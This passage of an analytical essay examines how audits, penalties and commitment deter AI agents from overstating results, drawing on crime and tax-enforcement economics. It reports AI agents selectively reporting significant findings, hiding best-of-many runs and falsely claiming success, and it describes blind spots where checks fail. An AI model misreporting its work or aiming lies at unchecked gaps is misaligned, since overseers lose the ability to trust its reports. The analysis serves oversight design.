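| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 31% | 7% |
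| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 35% | 10% |

A test chosen in advance would have been significant about 5 per cent of the time. The tests themselves were not at fault. Programs that Luna had written for this kind of trial found an effect in only 4.1 to 5.9 per cent of new datasets that had none.

A report can present a significant main finding without overstating it if it warns the reader. When the two Claude models reported a significant main finding, most of their reports stated in the opening that it did not hold up, for instance after a correction for the number of tests. Reports that had a significant main finding but gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening made up about 83 per cent of all reports from Luna, 62 per cent from Sol, 23 per cent from Sonnet and 19 per cent from Opus. Some of these reports disclosed the problem further down. Sol applied a correction somewhere in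 every report with a significant main finding, but a hurried reader would usually have missed it.

The behaviour also varies with the task. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages, asked for the most statistically compelling finding, and then reran the agents on random subsamples of the data. Sol chose its original analysis in 18.1 per cent of the subsamples where that analysis looked at least as strong as before, and in 8.9 per cent of the others. Sonnet chose its original analysis about 90 per cent of the time in both groups, and usually declined to lead with the most compelling result.

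Evidence from AI agents doing machine-learning research is mixed too. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an Epoch AI study in which agents submitted the best of many near-identical training runs and barely disclosed it. But in two case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents in those studies started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

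### What a check has to cover

Checking each sentence for truth misses this kind of overstatement, because the problem is what the report omits. In the scanner example, the company could check the winning setting, its score and the sample of files against the records, and all three would match.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the omitted material helps in detecting selective reporting. They assembled 200 projects by two AI systems that carry out research and write it up, half of which had selectively reported favourable test results. A language model that read only the finished paper could barely tell the two groups apart, flagging 32 per cent of the selective projects and 25 per cent of the others. When it also read the logs and code, it flagged 67 per cent of the selective projects and 27 per cent of the others.

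Logs let the company count the tests an agent ran, and a simple correction multiplies the p-value by that number. However, Gunsilius and colleagues point out that the count leaves out tests the agent would have run if the data had looked different. On subsamples of the minimum-wage data, the number of tests Sol reported ranged from 6 to 194. The correction can also be too harsh. Sol's correction for 26 tests raised its original p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while an estimate based on how much its choice depended on the result gave 0.053.

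One can also compare the attempts with analyses the agent never ran. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) uses AI agents to generate many defensible analyses of a dataset and finds where the reported one falls among them. Of the analyses by 42 human teams studying the same immigration data, 13.5 per cent fell in the most extreme 5 per cent of those the agents generated. This comparison can identify an unusual choice of analysis, but the result depends on which alternatives the agents generate.

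*Held-out data* removes the need to count how many settings the agent tried. The company keeps some files away from the agent, lets it choose a setting, and scores that setting on those files once. If the agent can see held-out scores while choosing, they become part of the search. Luo and colleagues tested for this in two systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. They gave each system's selection step five candidate experiments and reversed the candidates' test scores, so that the worst candidate in training and validation had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49 per cent of trials, compared with none when the scores agreed. Agent Laboratory chose it in 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent. The test scores therefore influenced the choice, but the experiment did not measure how much they inflated the published results.

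When nobody can collect new data, the company can rerun the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues do this on random subsamples and measure how much more often the agent picks its original analysis when the result looks strong. In the employment trials, Luna picked the original analysis again in 10.1 per cent of the subsamples where its result looked at least as strong as before, and in 0.31 per cent of the others. Adjusting for this difference reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98 to 5.1 per cent, but took 640 reruns for each result. With 240 reruns, the method detected a real effect on employment of 6.2 percentage points in 49.5 per cent of trials, while a test chosen in advance detected it in 78.8 per cent. Choosing the test in advance needs no reruns, but it gives up the open-ended search that made the agent useful.

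## How likely must a check be before overstating stops paying?

An overclaim is easier to expose than a selective report, because it contradicts a record that somebody can check. Suppose the agent in the file review has failed to review the whole program. It can admit this and earn h, or claim a full review and earn V. If a check exposes the false claim, the agent loses V and pays a further penalty L. The company checks a given report with probability p, the audit rate, and a check exposes a false report with probability s, its sensitivity. The probability of exposure is therefore ps, and a false claim earns on average

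(1 − ps)V − psL.

This is more than the admission earns when

ps < (V − h)/(V + L).

The top of the fraction is what the agent gains if it lies and nobody notices. The bottom is how much worse off the agent is if it is caught than if it gets away with the lie. When ps is above this threshold, the agent does better by admitting failure.

The table uses V = 1 and h = 0.4.

| Penalty L | Threshold for ps | Audit rate needed if s = 1 | Audit rate needed if s = 0.5 |
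|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 60% | Impossible |
| 2 | 0.2 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10% | 20% |

Halving the sensitivity doubles the audit rate needed. If there is also no penalty, the required rate is 120 per cent, so even checking every report would not deter overstating. Sensitivity also depends on the size of the lie. The earlier check of five random files would expose an agent that left 40 of the 100 unread 93 per cent of the time, but one that left five unread only 23 per cent of the time. With L = 2 and the same payoffs, the company would have to check 22 per cent of reports to deter the large lie and 87 per cent to deter the small one.

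The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same approach to income tax, modelling a taxpayer who decides how much income to declare when an audit might reveal the rest.

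Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, restate the condition for AI agents that justify their proposals to one another. They set the reward for an admission at zero and add the cost of writing each report. Their payoffs imply that lying stops paying when

ps(V + L) ≥ V + cost of the honest report − cost of the false report.

The condition printed in the paper has the two costs the wrong way round, so it implies that more detection is needed when lies are harder to write. The paper also reports an experiment in which one GPT-4.1 agent proposed trades and another approved or rejected them. Fewer than 1 per cent of the approved trades broke the rules at any audit rate, even at zero, where lying should always have had the higher payoff. However, the agents followed fixed prompts and did not learn from the payoffs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how agents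 trained on those payoffs would behave.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition of the same form for models in training. They call a behaviour "incentivized" only if the training signal makes it more likely, so the condition can apply to an agent that doesn't know p or s. The condition assumes a fixed audit rate, but a company that keeps finding honest reports may be tempted to stop checking.

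### When an admission earns nothing

If h = 0 and L = 0, the threshold is V/V = 1, so only certain detection deters a false claim. Even if checks expose 99 per cent of false claims, a false claim still earns 0.01V on average, while an admission earns nothing. A grader that gives 1 for apparent success and 0 for everything else creates this situation, because an exposed false claim scores the same as an admission.

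The company can lower the threshold by penalising exposed claims or rewarding admissions. With V = 1 and no reward for admissions (h = 0), a penalty of 1 lowers it to 50 per cent and a penalty of 9 lowers it to 10 per cent. With no penalty (L = 0), reaching 10 per cent would take a reward of 0.9 for an admission, which could make failure almost as attractive as success.

### More work or more admissions?

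So far the agent has already failed. Before starting, it can also decide whether to attempt the work. Let the attempt cost e and succeed with probability r. Success earns V. After a failure, the agent chooses whichever pays more, an admission or a false claim. The attempt is worthwhile when

e < r × the smaller of (V − h) and ps(V + L).

More checking raises the second term because it makes an unearned claim of success less valuable. The two terms are equal at the threshold for overstating. Beyond that threshold, more checking gives the agent no extra reason to work.

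Suppose V = 1, h = 0.4, L = 2 and r = 0.5. An easy task subtracts 0.1 from the agent's payoff and a hard one subtracts 0.4.

| Probability of exposure | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6.7% | Claims success without trying | Claims success without trying |
| 6.7% to 20% | Tries, and claims success even if it fails | Claims success without trying |
| Above 20% | Tries, and admits any failure | Admits failure without trying |

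Checks therefore produce more work on easy tasks and more admissions on hard ones. Both can help the company. But if the company raises h to 0.9, the agent no longer attempts even the easy task, because the attempt would improve its expected reward by at most 0.05, less than the 0.1 it would give up to make the attempt.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, reach a similar result for people who can either earn or fake what a scoring system rewards. In their example, a loan applicant just short of the required score can honestly earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or raise their real income at a cost of 0.8. They can also inflate their reported income at a cost of 0.3 or their reported assets at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender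 detects 5 per cent of fakes, faking the assets has the lowest total cost, at 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3. At 40 per cent, faking the assets costs 1.0 and faking the income costs 1.1, so the applicant earns the credential.

If both honest options cost 1.2 instead, each would cost more than acceptance is worth. The applicant would then fake the assets at any detection rate below 40 per cent and not apply at any rate above it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that, when honest improvement costs too much, deterrence "pushes the agent out rather than toward improvement".

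Agarwal and colleagues report that when they trained a model to solve programming problems without also training an auditor, the model ended up abstaining from nearly every problem. Such a model would score well on an evaluation that counted only false claims.

### Why not use a very large penalty?

Checks cost money, but announcing a larger penalty can cost almost nothing. Becker points out that if offenders care only about the average outcome and are punished with fines, society can save money by making detection very rare and fines very large. In the file review, a penalty of 59 would lower the threshold probability of a check to 1 per cent.

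However, penalties usually have an upper limit. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cap theirs because statutes and limited liability restrict how much someone can lose. Developers often clip or rescale rewards to keep training stable, which can have the same effect. If a developer intends L = 59 but clips every score at −1, the effective penalty is 1 and the threshold is 30 per cent. Rare checks also give a noisy signal. If each false report has a 1 per cent chance of being exposed, a batch of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no exposed reports. An update on that batch would favour lying, even if lying loses on average.

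A principal that cannot impose a fine can withhold future work. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that a long relationship can partly substitute for monitoring, because an agent that expects future rewards has more to lose. The value of the lost work adds to L in the deterrence condition. The threat of losing future work gives a model no reason to be honest if training scores each run separately.

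A principal can also cancel past rewards. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, notes that someone who commits n offences, each with a probability p of detection, has a probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of getting caught at least once. An agent that makes 20 false reports, each with a 10 per cent chance of exposure, therefore has an 88 per cent chance of being exposed at least once. Suppose the principal responds to one exposure by rechecking everything and cancelling the reward for every false claim. With V = 1, h = 0.4 and L = 0, an agent that has failed 20 tasks earns 8 by admitting every failure. On average, it earns about 2.4 by lying about all of them, but about 9.0 by lying about four and admitting the other 16. Cancelling past rewards makes lies less frequent here without eliminating them. Stigler likewise expects criminals to prefer a few large crimes to many small ones.

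If the penalty is equally severe for every false claim, an agent that is going to lie has little reason to keep the lie small. Stigler observes that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal $5,000. Similarly, suppose the company pays for each file the agent claims to have read, and every false claim carries the same penalty and chance of exposure. An agent that has read 60 files and is going to lie does better by claiming 100 than by claiming 61. The penalty should therefore increase with the size of the overstatement.

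Attitudes to risk matter too. A 10 per cent chance of losing 10 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 have the same average loss, but a risk-averse person prefers the first. Becker shows that raising the probability of punishment deters more than raising its severity by the same percentage if offenders like risk, and less if they dislike it. Judges often said that certainty of detection mattered more than severity. In Becker's model, that is true only if offenders like risk.

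Training on average reward is neutral towards risk, but other selection methods need not be. Some developers run a task several times and train only on the run with the highest score. Suppose an agent fails a task in four runs, claims success in all four, and each claim has a 50 per cent chance of exposure. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least one false claim goes undetected and earns the full V. Increasing L would not help, because the developer discards the exposed runs anyway. Careless laboratories spread for a similar reason in the simulation by Smaldino and McElreath.

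### False alarms and honest mistakes

Checks sometimes flag true reports. Let f be the probability that a check wrongly flags a true claim of success, and suppose the agent then loses V and pays L. A true claim now earns V − pf(V + L) on average, and a false one earns V − ps(V + L). The difference between them is

p(s − f)(V + L).

The difference between how often a checker flags false reports and how often it flags true ones motivates an agent to do the work instead of just claiming it. If a checker flags 80 per cent of false reports but also 40 per cent of true ones, the company must audit twice as often to motivate the agent as much as it would with a checker that catches the same share of false reports and raises no false alarms. Stigler makes the same point about courts, arguing that convicting innocent people encourages crime.

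When audits are just frequent enough to remove the gain from overstating, an honest agent loses an average of (f/s)(V − h) per report to false alarms. With f = 0.05, s = 0.5 and V − h = 0.6, this is 0.06, whether the company uses many checks and small penalties or few checks and large ones. Using fewer checks and larger penalties concentrates the losses on fewer reports. With L = 2 and an audit rate of 40 per cent, the agent loses 3 on 2 per cent of honest reports, compared with 6 on 1 per cent when L = 5 and the audit rate is 20 per cent.

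If a penalty's harm to honest agents rises faster than its size, more checks with smaller penalties are fairer to them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that ignores this harm will prefer the largest penalty allowed, because it then needs fewer checks.

They also find that a lender can check too much. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, being flagged is worth −19, faking costs 0.2, and the lender flags honest applicants a tenth as often as it flags fakes. Faking stops paying once the lender detects 4 per cent of fakes. A higher detection rate only hurts honest applicants, and above 50 per cent qualified people stop applying.

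An agent can also be unsure whether it succeeded. Suppose it has edited a program but not tested it, and the chance that the edit failed is u. Claiming success pays more than admitting failure when

u × ps(V + L) < V − h.

With V = 1, h = 0.4 and L = 5, an exposure probability just above 10 per cent deters only an agent that is almost certain it failed. An agent with an even chance of having failed will still claim success until the exposure probability reaches 20 per cent. If exposure is certain, agents claim success only when they are more than 90 per cent sure, so the company no longer hears about many edits that probably work. It could avoid this by accepting a third kind of report, that the agent made the edit but did not test it.

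### Combining several checks

A company can examine a report in more than one way, for example by reading the tool records, asking for a quotation from each file and rerunning part of the review. If K checks are independent and each has sensitivity s, the probability that at least one of them exposes a false report is

1 − (1 − s)^K.

The table shows the effect for s = 0.5, again with V = 1 and h = 0.4.

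| Checks per audited report | Combined sensitivity | Audit rate needed, L = 0 | Audit rate needed, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Impossible | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 27% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 69% | 23% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 64% | 21% |

The second check helps much more than the fourth. However many checks the company adds, it still has to audit at least 60 per cent of reports when L = 0 and 20 per cent when L = 2, because a check cannot expose a lie in a report that nobody audits.

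These figures depend on the checks failing independently. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of false reports get past every check, and that the checks are independent on the rest. If each check still catches half of all false reports, three of them together catch 68 per cent instead of 87.5 per cent. No number of such checks can catch more than 70 per cent. Three language models given the same brief could easily miss the same false reports, since none of them has access to a record of which files the agent opened.

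Optimisation can make a shared blind spot worse. The 30 per cent figure describes the false reports the agent writes now. If lies in the blind spot earn more reward than admissions while other lies earn less, training will favour the lies that no check can catch. For those lies s is zero, so neither a higher audit rate nor a larger penalty deters them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find the same pattern when applicants can fake a qualification in several ways, because checks deter an applicant only if they make every profitable way of faking it unattractive.

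The company can also ask for claims that are harder to fake. If a false report needs both a forged record and an invented quotation, and the company has an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting each, it has a 36 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

### What Su's gaming bound limits

Su uses the formula for combined detection to argue for a "gaming bound", a limit on the share of claimed successes that are false (the gaming rate). According to Su's theorem, this rate cannot exceed the probability that every check misses a false claim, which is (1 − s)^K for K independent checks of sensitivity s. Four such checks with s = 0.5 would therefore keep the gaming rate at or below 6.25 per cent.

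The theorem assumes that a false claim is unprofitable if exposed and otherwise earns the same reward as a true one. A false claim is then profitable only if every check misses it, so the proof concludes that the share of claims that can be profitably false is at most the probability of a miss. But the agent must decide what to claim before it knows whether the checks will miss a lie. It will lie whenever lying is profitable on average, including in cases where it is later caught.

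The theorem has a counterexample that satisfies both assumptions. Suppose the company checks every report and catches half of the false ones, with V = 1, h = 0 and L = 0.5. A false claim earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, so an agent that has failed will always claim success. If it fails 90 of 100 tasks, it still makes 100 claims, and 90 per cent of them are false, whereas the bound allows at most 50 per cent. The bound also fails if the exposed claims are removed, because about 55 claims remain and 45 of those, or 82 per cent, are false.

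The bound does limit how many false claims pass undetected. About 45 of the 100 original claims were false and escaped the checks, which is below 50 per cent. On average, this share cannot exceed the probability of a miss, however often the agent lies. A company that mainly wants to limit undetected lies can therefore use the formula, provided that it knows how sensitive the checks are and that they are independent.

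To predict how often the agent lies, the company also needs to know V, h and L, none of which appears in the bound. If the company raises L from 0.5 to 2 in the same example, the agent loses 0.5 on average per false claim and has no reason to make one, yet the bound stays at 50 per cent. Su leaves to future work a full treatment of how agents respond to verification. In Su's simulation, cutting the performance review from several measures to one raised the gaming rate only from 11.5 to 11.7 per cent, although some of the measures, such as speed and cost, would not expose a false claim.

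## What happens when checking is expensive?

With a penalty of 2, the deterrence threshold in the file review is 20 per cent, so an audit rate just above that should lead every agent that fails to admit it. But the company would then be paying for checks that never find anything, and it could save money by stopping. How much agents overstate therefore depends on *commitment*, the company's ability to bind itself in advance to an audit rate.

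### Contracts that fix the checks in advance

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor who finances a project whose return only the entrepreneur sees. The investor can learn the true return only through a costly check. Before the project starts, they agree which returns will lead to a check and what the entrepreneur will pay in each case. Townsend assumes that both can commit to this agreement.

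All unchecked reports must carry the same payment, because otherwise the entrepreneur would always give the one with the lowest payment. A report that leads to a check must cost the entrepreneur less than this fixed payment, even counting the cost of the check, or the entrepreneur would avoid making it. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract requires a check only when the return is below some cutoff. This resembles ordinary debt, in which the borrower either pays a fixed sum or declares bankruptcy and lets the lender inspect the accounts. It also resembles insurance with a deductible, where the insurer examines only losses large enough to claim.

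In both cases, the checks target the reports a liar would want to make. An entrepreneur gains by reporting a low return, while an agent in the file review gains by reporting success, so the company can accept the agent's admissions of failure without checking them.

### Why random checks can cost less

Townsend also found that a fixed rule can be wasteful. Suppose a project returns 100 with 60 per cent probability and 20 otherwise. The entrepreneur owes the investor 60, but pays only 20 if the project returns 20. Under a fixed rule, the investor checks every report of 20, which means checking 40 per cent of projects.

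Now suppose that an entrepreneur who hides a return of 100 keeps 80 if no check comes and nothing if one does. Reporting the return honestly leaves the entrepreneur with 40. A 50 per cent chance of a check is enough to remove the gain from hiding, and it halves the number of checks. Townsend acknowledges that this weakens the results about fixed rules. He notes that governments time bank audits somewhat randomly and that companies use random checks on their own divisions.

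In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) let the principal reward honesty as well. Their model applies to tax collectors, managers, and brigands who demand tribute from a village without knowing what anyone owns. In their numerical example, half of the people own 1 unit, a quarter own 2 and a quarter own 3. An audit costs 1 and always reveals the truth, and anyone caught lying loses everything. The table shows the scheme that raises the most money after audit costs.

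| Reported wealth | Payment without an audit | Chance of an audit | Payment after an honest report is audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | Never audited |

Nobody gains by lying. Someone who owns 3 keeps 0.8 on average whichever level they report, and someone who owns 2 keeps 0.4 whether they report 2 or 1. The scheme raises 1.1 per person after costs. The best fixed rules, such as demanding 2 from everyone and auditing everyone who claims to own 1, raise only 1.0.

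People who honestly report 2 hand over everything they have, but get it all back if they are audited. This refund lets the principal demand a high payment up front, which makes reporting 2 less attractive to people who own 3. They would make the same payment but could never collect the refund. Border and Sobel prove that in any efficient scheme of this kind, honest people are at least as well off after an audit as without one. This also holds for people who dislike risk.

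### What honesty costs a committed company

Suppose agents in the file review fail 40 per cent of their tasks, and V = 1, h = 0.4, L = 2 and s = 1. If all of them report honestly, the company receives 60 claims of success per 100 tasks. Auditing 20 per cent of those claims takes 12 checks, or 12 hours at an hour per check.

The audit rate has to be slightly above 20 per cent, because at exactly 20 per cent a failed agent earns the same on average by lying as by admitting failure. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) assume that indifferent agents choose whatever is worst for the principal, and prove that an exactly optimal audit policy may then not exist. In the file review, 20.1 per cent works and 20.01 per cent works with fewer checks, but 20 per cent fails. In practice the difference is negligible.

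A committed company may find checking worthwhile even when a single check takes more time than the lie it could expose would waste. Suppose that relying on a false claim wastes 10 hours. If nobody checks, all 40 failed agents claim success and the company loses 400 hours. If 12 checks of 30 hours each deter all of them from lying, the company loses only 360 hours, even though the checks catch no one.

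### The temptation to stop

A company that expects only honest reports would rather skip each of those 12 checks when the time comes. Border and Sobel point out that their principal has reason to back out of an audit that will reveal nothing new and may require a refund. If agents foresee this, or training exposes them to the lower actual audit rate, the announced rate no longer deters them.

In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) therefore drop the assumption that the tax agency commits to an audit policy in advance. Taxpayers in their model report first, and the agency then decides whether an audit is worth its cost. This rules out what they call "empty threats". Models of this type are known as *inspection games*.

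In the file review, let g be what the company gains by catching a false claim, and c the cost of a check. A check pays for itself only if the share of success reports that are false is at least c/g. There are two unstable situations:

- If fewer than c/g of the reports are false, the company stops checking, and then every failed agent gains by claiming success.
- If more than c/g are false, the company checks every claim of success, and then no failed agent gains by lying.

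If neither side has a reason to change, the false share must be c/g and the audit rate must be (V − h)/(V + L), which is 20 per cent here. This is called a *mixed equilibrium*, because only some failed agents lie and only some reports get checked.

To find how many agents lie, let m be the share of failed agents that claim success. Per 100 tasks there are 60 true claims and 40m false ones, so

40m/(60 + 40m) = c/g,

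which gives

m = 1.5 × (c/g)/(1 − c/g).

The table uses g = 10 hours. Total cost is the time spent on checks plus 10 hours for each undetected false claim.

| Time per check | c/g | Failed agents that overstate | False claims per 100 tasks | Checks per 100 tasks | Total cost without commitment | Total cost with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1 | 17% | 6.7 | 13.3 | 67 hours | 12 hours |
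| 3 hours | 0.3 | 64% | 25.7 | 17.1 | 257 hours | 36 hours |
| 5 hours | 0.5 | 100% | 40 | 0 | 400 hours | 60 hours |

Checking stops once c/g exceeds 0.4. Even if every failed agent lies, only 40 per cent of success reports are false, so a check then costs more than it gains on average. Graetz and colleagues find the same outcome for taxes when audits are expensive enough or when few taxpayers are willing to cheat.

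Below that point, the company makes more checks as each check takes longer. The audit rate per report stays at 20 per cent, but there are more claims of success to audit. These checks bring no net gain, because at a false share of c/g each one saves only as much time as it takes. With one-hour checks, the company spends 13.3 hours to catch 1.3 false claims, which saves it 13.3 hours. The other 5.3 false claims go undetected and lose it 53 hours.

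Less sensitive checks raise the share of false success reports further. If a check exposes only half of the false reports it examines, it is worth running only when the share of false reports is twice as high. With one-hour checks, 20 per cent of success reports would then be false, instead of 10 per cent.

### Honest agents and limited budgets

The equilibrium doesn't require any agent to randomise. A rate of 17 per cent could mean that one failed agent in six always lies and the rest never do. Graetz and colleagues model taxpayers who cheat when it pays alongside "habitual compliers", who report truthfully whatever the incentives. They find that changing the mix doesn't affect the total amount of cheating, as long as enough people are willing to cheat.

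The same would happen in the file review. Suppose the company replaces half of its agents with ones that never lie, but can't tell the two kinds apart. With one-hour checks, the remaining agents would overstate after 33 per cent of their failures instead of 17 per cent, so the company would receive as many false claims as before. The number of false claims would begin to fall only once more than 83 per cent of the agents were honest, and there would then be too few to justify checking.

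A fixed budget can also remove deterrence. Suppose the company has the budget for only 10 checks per 100 tasks. It receives at least 60 claims of success, so it can check at most 17 per cent of them, which is below the threshold. Every failed agent then claims success, and the 10 checks catch about four of the 40 false claims. Two more checks per 100 tasks, combined with commitment, would have deterred nearly all the false claims.

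The drop is this sudden partly because agents can only lie or tell the truth. Graetz and colleagues discuss a related model in which income can take any value in a range. In that model, a tight budget leads taxpayers to hide more income but doesn't cause a collapse. Agents that can choose how many unread files to report as read might respond just as gradually.

### Does a harsher penalty reduce overstatement?

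If the company cannot commit to an audit rate, raising the penalty L from 2 to 5 lowers the equilibrium audit rate from 20 to 10 per cent and leaves the share of false claims at c/g. In the earlier analysis, which took the audit rate as given, a higher penalty could only discourage lying.

An agent that fails a task now has more to lose by lying, so at first fewer of them lie. The company then catches fewer lies and cuts back on checks until lying is as attractive as before. When each check takes an hour, the number of checks falls from 13.3 to 6.7 per 100 tasks. The number of false claims stays at 6.7, but the number that go undetected rises from 5.3 to 6.0. Raising the reward for admitting failure from 0.4 to 0.7 has the same effect.

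Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, made this argument about speeding drivers and the police. Tsebelis calls it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to treat the police like the weather. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people carry umbrellas, but the police have less reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds. On this view, economists who follow Becker wrongly treated the chance of detection as fixed. Tsebelis restated the case in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

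The practical advice is therefore to change the checker's incentives. In the file review, if better tool logs cut a check from three hours to one, the share of failed agents that overstate would fall from 64 to 17 per cent. A bonus for each false claim a reviewer finds would also work, because it raises the reviewer's own g.

As evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support because poor data could also hide a moderate deterrent effect. Tsebelis himself notes that places with rising crime may adopt harsher penalties, which makes the effect harder to measure.

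### Where the argument breaks down

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, reply that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. A company that commits to its audit rate moves first. Raising L from 2 to 5 lets it cut its checks from 12 to 6 per 100 tasks while every report stays honest. Das and colleagues prove a similar result for their model with commitment, in which higher penalties or cheaper audits never leave the principal worse off.

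Hirshleifer and Rasmusen add that, even when both sides move at once, the result holds only for discrete choices and sufficiently small changes in payoffs. A large change can create deterrence where there was none. Suppose checks take an hour but expose only half of the false claims they examine, and L = 0. No audit rate can then deter lying, so all failed agents lie and 40 per cent of success reports are false. Raising L to 2 makes deterrence possible and cuts the false share to 20 per cent. Raising it further to 5 leaves the share unchanged.

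It also matters who receives the penalty. In the basic model of Graetz and colleagues, higher fines do reduce cheating, because the tax agency wants revenue and keeps the fines. The share of low-income reports that are false is

c/(extra tax recovered + fine).

A higher fine makes each audit more profitable, so the agency tolerates less cheating before it acts. If the agency cares only about the hidden income it uncovers, the level of cheating does not depend on the fine. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) likewise argues that Tsebelis's result is misleading for tax evasion because the two sides' payoffs are not independent.

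In the file review, a human contractor might have to compensate the company for a false report. If the compensation were worth 10 hours, g would double from 10 to 20 hours and the false share would halve. When the agent is a model in training, however, the developer subtracts the penalty from the model's reward, and the company receives nothing. The case Tsebelis describes therefore fits better, provided the company adjusts its checks in response to their results.

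In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis answered critics with two further models, one in which each side is uncertain about the other and one in which each has several options. Penalties didn't affect crime in either model, so the result doesn't depend on perfect information or on having only two choices. The objection about commitment still applies.

### Which arrangements resemble commitment?

An employee who reads each brief and then decides whether to open the tool records has not committed to checking them. After months of accurate briefs, the employee has little reason to keep opening them. Similarly, a tax agency that selects returns by how much money an audit is likely to recover will stop auditing any group that becomes honest.

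The US tax authority has also run an audit programme that comes closer to commitment. Graetz and colleagues describe how it chose taxpayers at random and examined their returns line by line. The programme's main purpose was to help the agency choose which other returns to audit, so auditing an honest return was still useful and the agency had less reason to cancel the audit. A company could likewise use random checks of its agents' briefs to measure how often the briefs are wrong.

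A principal can also hand the decision to someone with different incentives. Border and Sobel suggest that their brigands might set up a bureaucracy whose officials have no reason to abandon the announced scheme. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) show in *Delegation as Commitment* that a government can achieve the same welfare as with full commitment by putting tax audits in the hands of a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals. The government does worse if it keeps control of the audits and commits to the same totals itself. The company in the file review could pay an outside reviewer to check a fixed share of briefs regardless of what the checks find, but this works only if the company can't easily cancel the contract.

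Legislators often set the fines while the tax agency chooses the audits, so a higher fine may lead the agency to audit less. McCubbin, who reviewed theories of tax enforcement for the US Treasury, concludes that legislators and the agency may need to coordinate closely under both models with commitment and game-theory models.

Developers of AI agents can commit to an audit rate by writing it into the training program, which will apply it however many honest reports come in, unless someone edits the code. A simple rate may be enough, since Das and colleagues find that, under their assumptions, adjusting audits to the mix of reports gives a committed principal no advantage. If a developer stops training a model before release, cutting the audit rate afterwards won't change the model's incentives, because the model is no longer learning from rewards. But if the developer uses scores from everyday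 work for further training, the lower rate affects the next version.

### When work becomes cheaper than checking

AI agents make reports easier to produce, but checking them may still take a person's time. Rogero expects that checking could become the bottleneck in programming, which would weaken deterrence in two ways.

One difficulty is the volume of work. Suppose the company's workload grows from 100 tasks to 1,000, but it still has only 12 hours for checking. If there are 600 honest claims of success and each check takes an hour, the company can check only 2 per cent of them. To deter lying at that checking rate, even a committed company would have to raise the penalty from 2 to 29.

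The other is that mistakes may become quicker to fix. If another agent can quickly redo an unfinished review, a false claim might lose the company 3 hours instead of 10. Each false claim then does less damage, but the company also has less reason to check. If a check still takes an hour, c/g rises from 0.1 to 0.33, and without commitment the share of failed agents that overstate rises from 17 to 75 per cent. Overall, false claims waste more time, with the total rising from 67 to 90 hours per 100 tasks.

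AI could also make checking cheaper. Das and colleagues discuss government benefits, where officials have too little time to verify every application, and suggest that AI could flag a limited number of applicants for people to audit. For the company in the file review, the share of success reports that are false will fall only if c falls faster than g. If both fall by half, the share will stay the same.

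## Which reports should be checked?

A company that can't make its checks cheaper can still choose which reports to check. In the examples so far, the company never checked admissions of failure and was equally likely to check any claim of success. But agents claim more in some briefs than in others, and a company that checks only the boldest briefs gives its agents a reason to make false claims that are slightly less bold.

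### Setting the audit rate by the size of the claim

Das and colleagues model agents of several *types*, ranked from low to high. In the file review, an agent's type could be the share of the program it actually reviewed. Each agent reports a type, which may be false, and receives a higher payment for reporting a higher type. The principal commits to a probability of checking each possible report. Checks always reveal the truth, and an agent caught lying pays a penalty that depends only on the type it claimed. The penalty includes the lost payment, so it corresponds to V + L in the earlier formulas.

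A false report is therefore worth the same to every agent that makes it:

payment − audit probability × penalty.

Each agent compares what it would earn from its most valuable lie with its payment for telling the truth. Types below a threshold would earn more by lying, so they overstate, while higher types tell the truth.

To keep the value of a false report down to a target u, the principal sets

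audit probability = (payment − u)/penalty.

Suppose the company pays 1 for reviewing half of the files, 2 for three-quarters and 3 for all of them. The penalty is 4 for falsely claiming to have reviewed three-quarters and 5 for falsely claiming to have reviewed all.

| Audit rate, "three-quarters" | Audit rate, "all" | Value of false "three-quarters" | Value of false "all" | What agents that reviewed half report |
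|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 1.00 | 1.75 | All |
| 0% | 41% | 2.00 | 0.95 | Three-quarters |
| 26.25% | 41% | 0.95 | 0.95 | The truth |
| 12.5% | 30% | 1.50 | 1.50 | Either false claim |

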